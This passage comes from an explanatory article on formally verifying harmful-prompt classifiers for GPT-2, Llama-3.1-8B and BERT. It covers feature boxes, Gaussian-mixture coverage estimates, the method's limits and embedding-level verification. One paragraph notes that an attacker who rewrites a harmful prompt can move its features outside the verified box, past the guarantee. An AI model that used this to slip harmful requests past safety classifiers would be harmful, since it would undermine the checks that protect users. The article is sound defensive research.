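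The number of features may be a simpler explanation. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so the earlier limit of 2d/(n + 1) allows up to 83% of new prompts to fall outside a box built from 9,900 prompts, and 77% did. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 features, which lowers the limit to 16%, and 17% of new prompts fell outside. The limit isn't exact here because the researchers used the same prompts to rotate the axes, and 100 test prompts give only a rough estimate. Still, the agreement suggests that Llama's box might contain far more new prompts if it were built from a million examples.

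### Coverage under a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also tried a method that gives a probability instead of SAT or UNSAT. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a combination of one or more bell-shaped distributions, to the features of the harmful prompts, and calculated the probability that the classifier would block a point drawn from it.

The calculation is short because the sum in the tail is linear. If a component of the mixture has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sum is normally distributed with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The score exceeds τ when the sum exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so the normal distribution gives the probability. For a mixture with several components, the researchers took the weighted average of the components' probabilities.

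| Classifier | Harmful test prompts blocked, optimal threshold | Mixture blocked, optimal threshold | Mixture blocked, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

The mixture results are probabilities under a fitted model, so they can differ a lot from the share of real prompts that the classifier blocks. BERT blocked 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts, but only 55% of its fitted distribution. The test results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same prompts, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

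For BERT, the mixture had only one component. Fitting one Gaussian to the features and passing it through the tail gives the same result as fitting a normal curve to the 10,000 sums. The 55% therefore depends on how well a normal curve describes those sums. The researchers already had the data to count the prompts with scores above the threshold, which would have avoided assuming a normal distribution.

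The 100% for BERT must be rounded, because a normal distribution leaves some probability below any threshold. At least one of the 10,000 harmful prompts had a score of 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13. At this lower threshold, BERT blocked all 100 harmful prompts in the test set, but its precision of 63% means that it also blocked 59 of the 100 benign ones.

For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between features, because estimating them all requires many more prompts than features. They acknowledge this may make the fitted distribution too narrow. Ignoring correlations may also explain why the mixture result is lower than the test result, since correlations affect the variance of the sum.

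### What an UNSAT answer would cover

Kezins and colleagues list several limits of their method. A box built from toxic prompts gives no guarantee about other kinds of harm, such as advice on weapons or self-harm. They can't turn a counterexample back into text, so a SAT answer does not give a developer a new prompt to examine. The method also gives no information about how the encoder computes its features.

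The last of these limits matters most for security, because an attacker who rewrites a harmful prompt may move its features out of the box, where the proof would not apply. The runtime monitor of Cheng and colleagues is hard to use here because a box of harmful prompts should exclude ordinary ones, so a prompt outside it could be harmless or a new kind of attack. The developer could add a second set of boxes for benign prompts and flag anything outside both sets, but this would produce the false alarms described in the section on monitoring.

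If a developer trusts a box to contain only harmful prompts, the system could also simply block every prompt whose features fall inside the box, whatever its score. The property would then hold by construction, even for a box where the verifier now returns SAT. For a box like GPT-2's, which contains many benign prompts, this rule would cause many false alarms, but so would a classifier that satisfied the property.

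Verifying the encoder along with the tail would avoid some of these problems, but it has only been possible for much smaller models. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) started verification at the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They trained these embeddings so that synonyms, or words that differ only in gender, lie close together. For each sentence, they then computed how far all the embeddings could move without changing the prediction. If every listed substitute lies within this distance, the prediction stays the same for any combination of substitutions.

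An engineer can understand this guarantee in terms of actual sentences, which isn't possible for a box of features after the encoder. But the proofs become much harder as the model gets deeper. Chen and colleagues tested transformers that predict salary on 50 sentences describing people's demographic data. With 8 blocks, they proved for 90% of the sentences that changing gendered words would not affect the prediction. With 10 blocks, the share fell to 12%, although both models had a test accuracy of 88%. They could not tell whether the deeper model was less fair or just harder to verify. For a toxicity classifier with 3 blocks, their proofs covered half of the sentences. All of these models are much shallower than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks.
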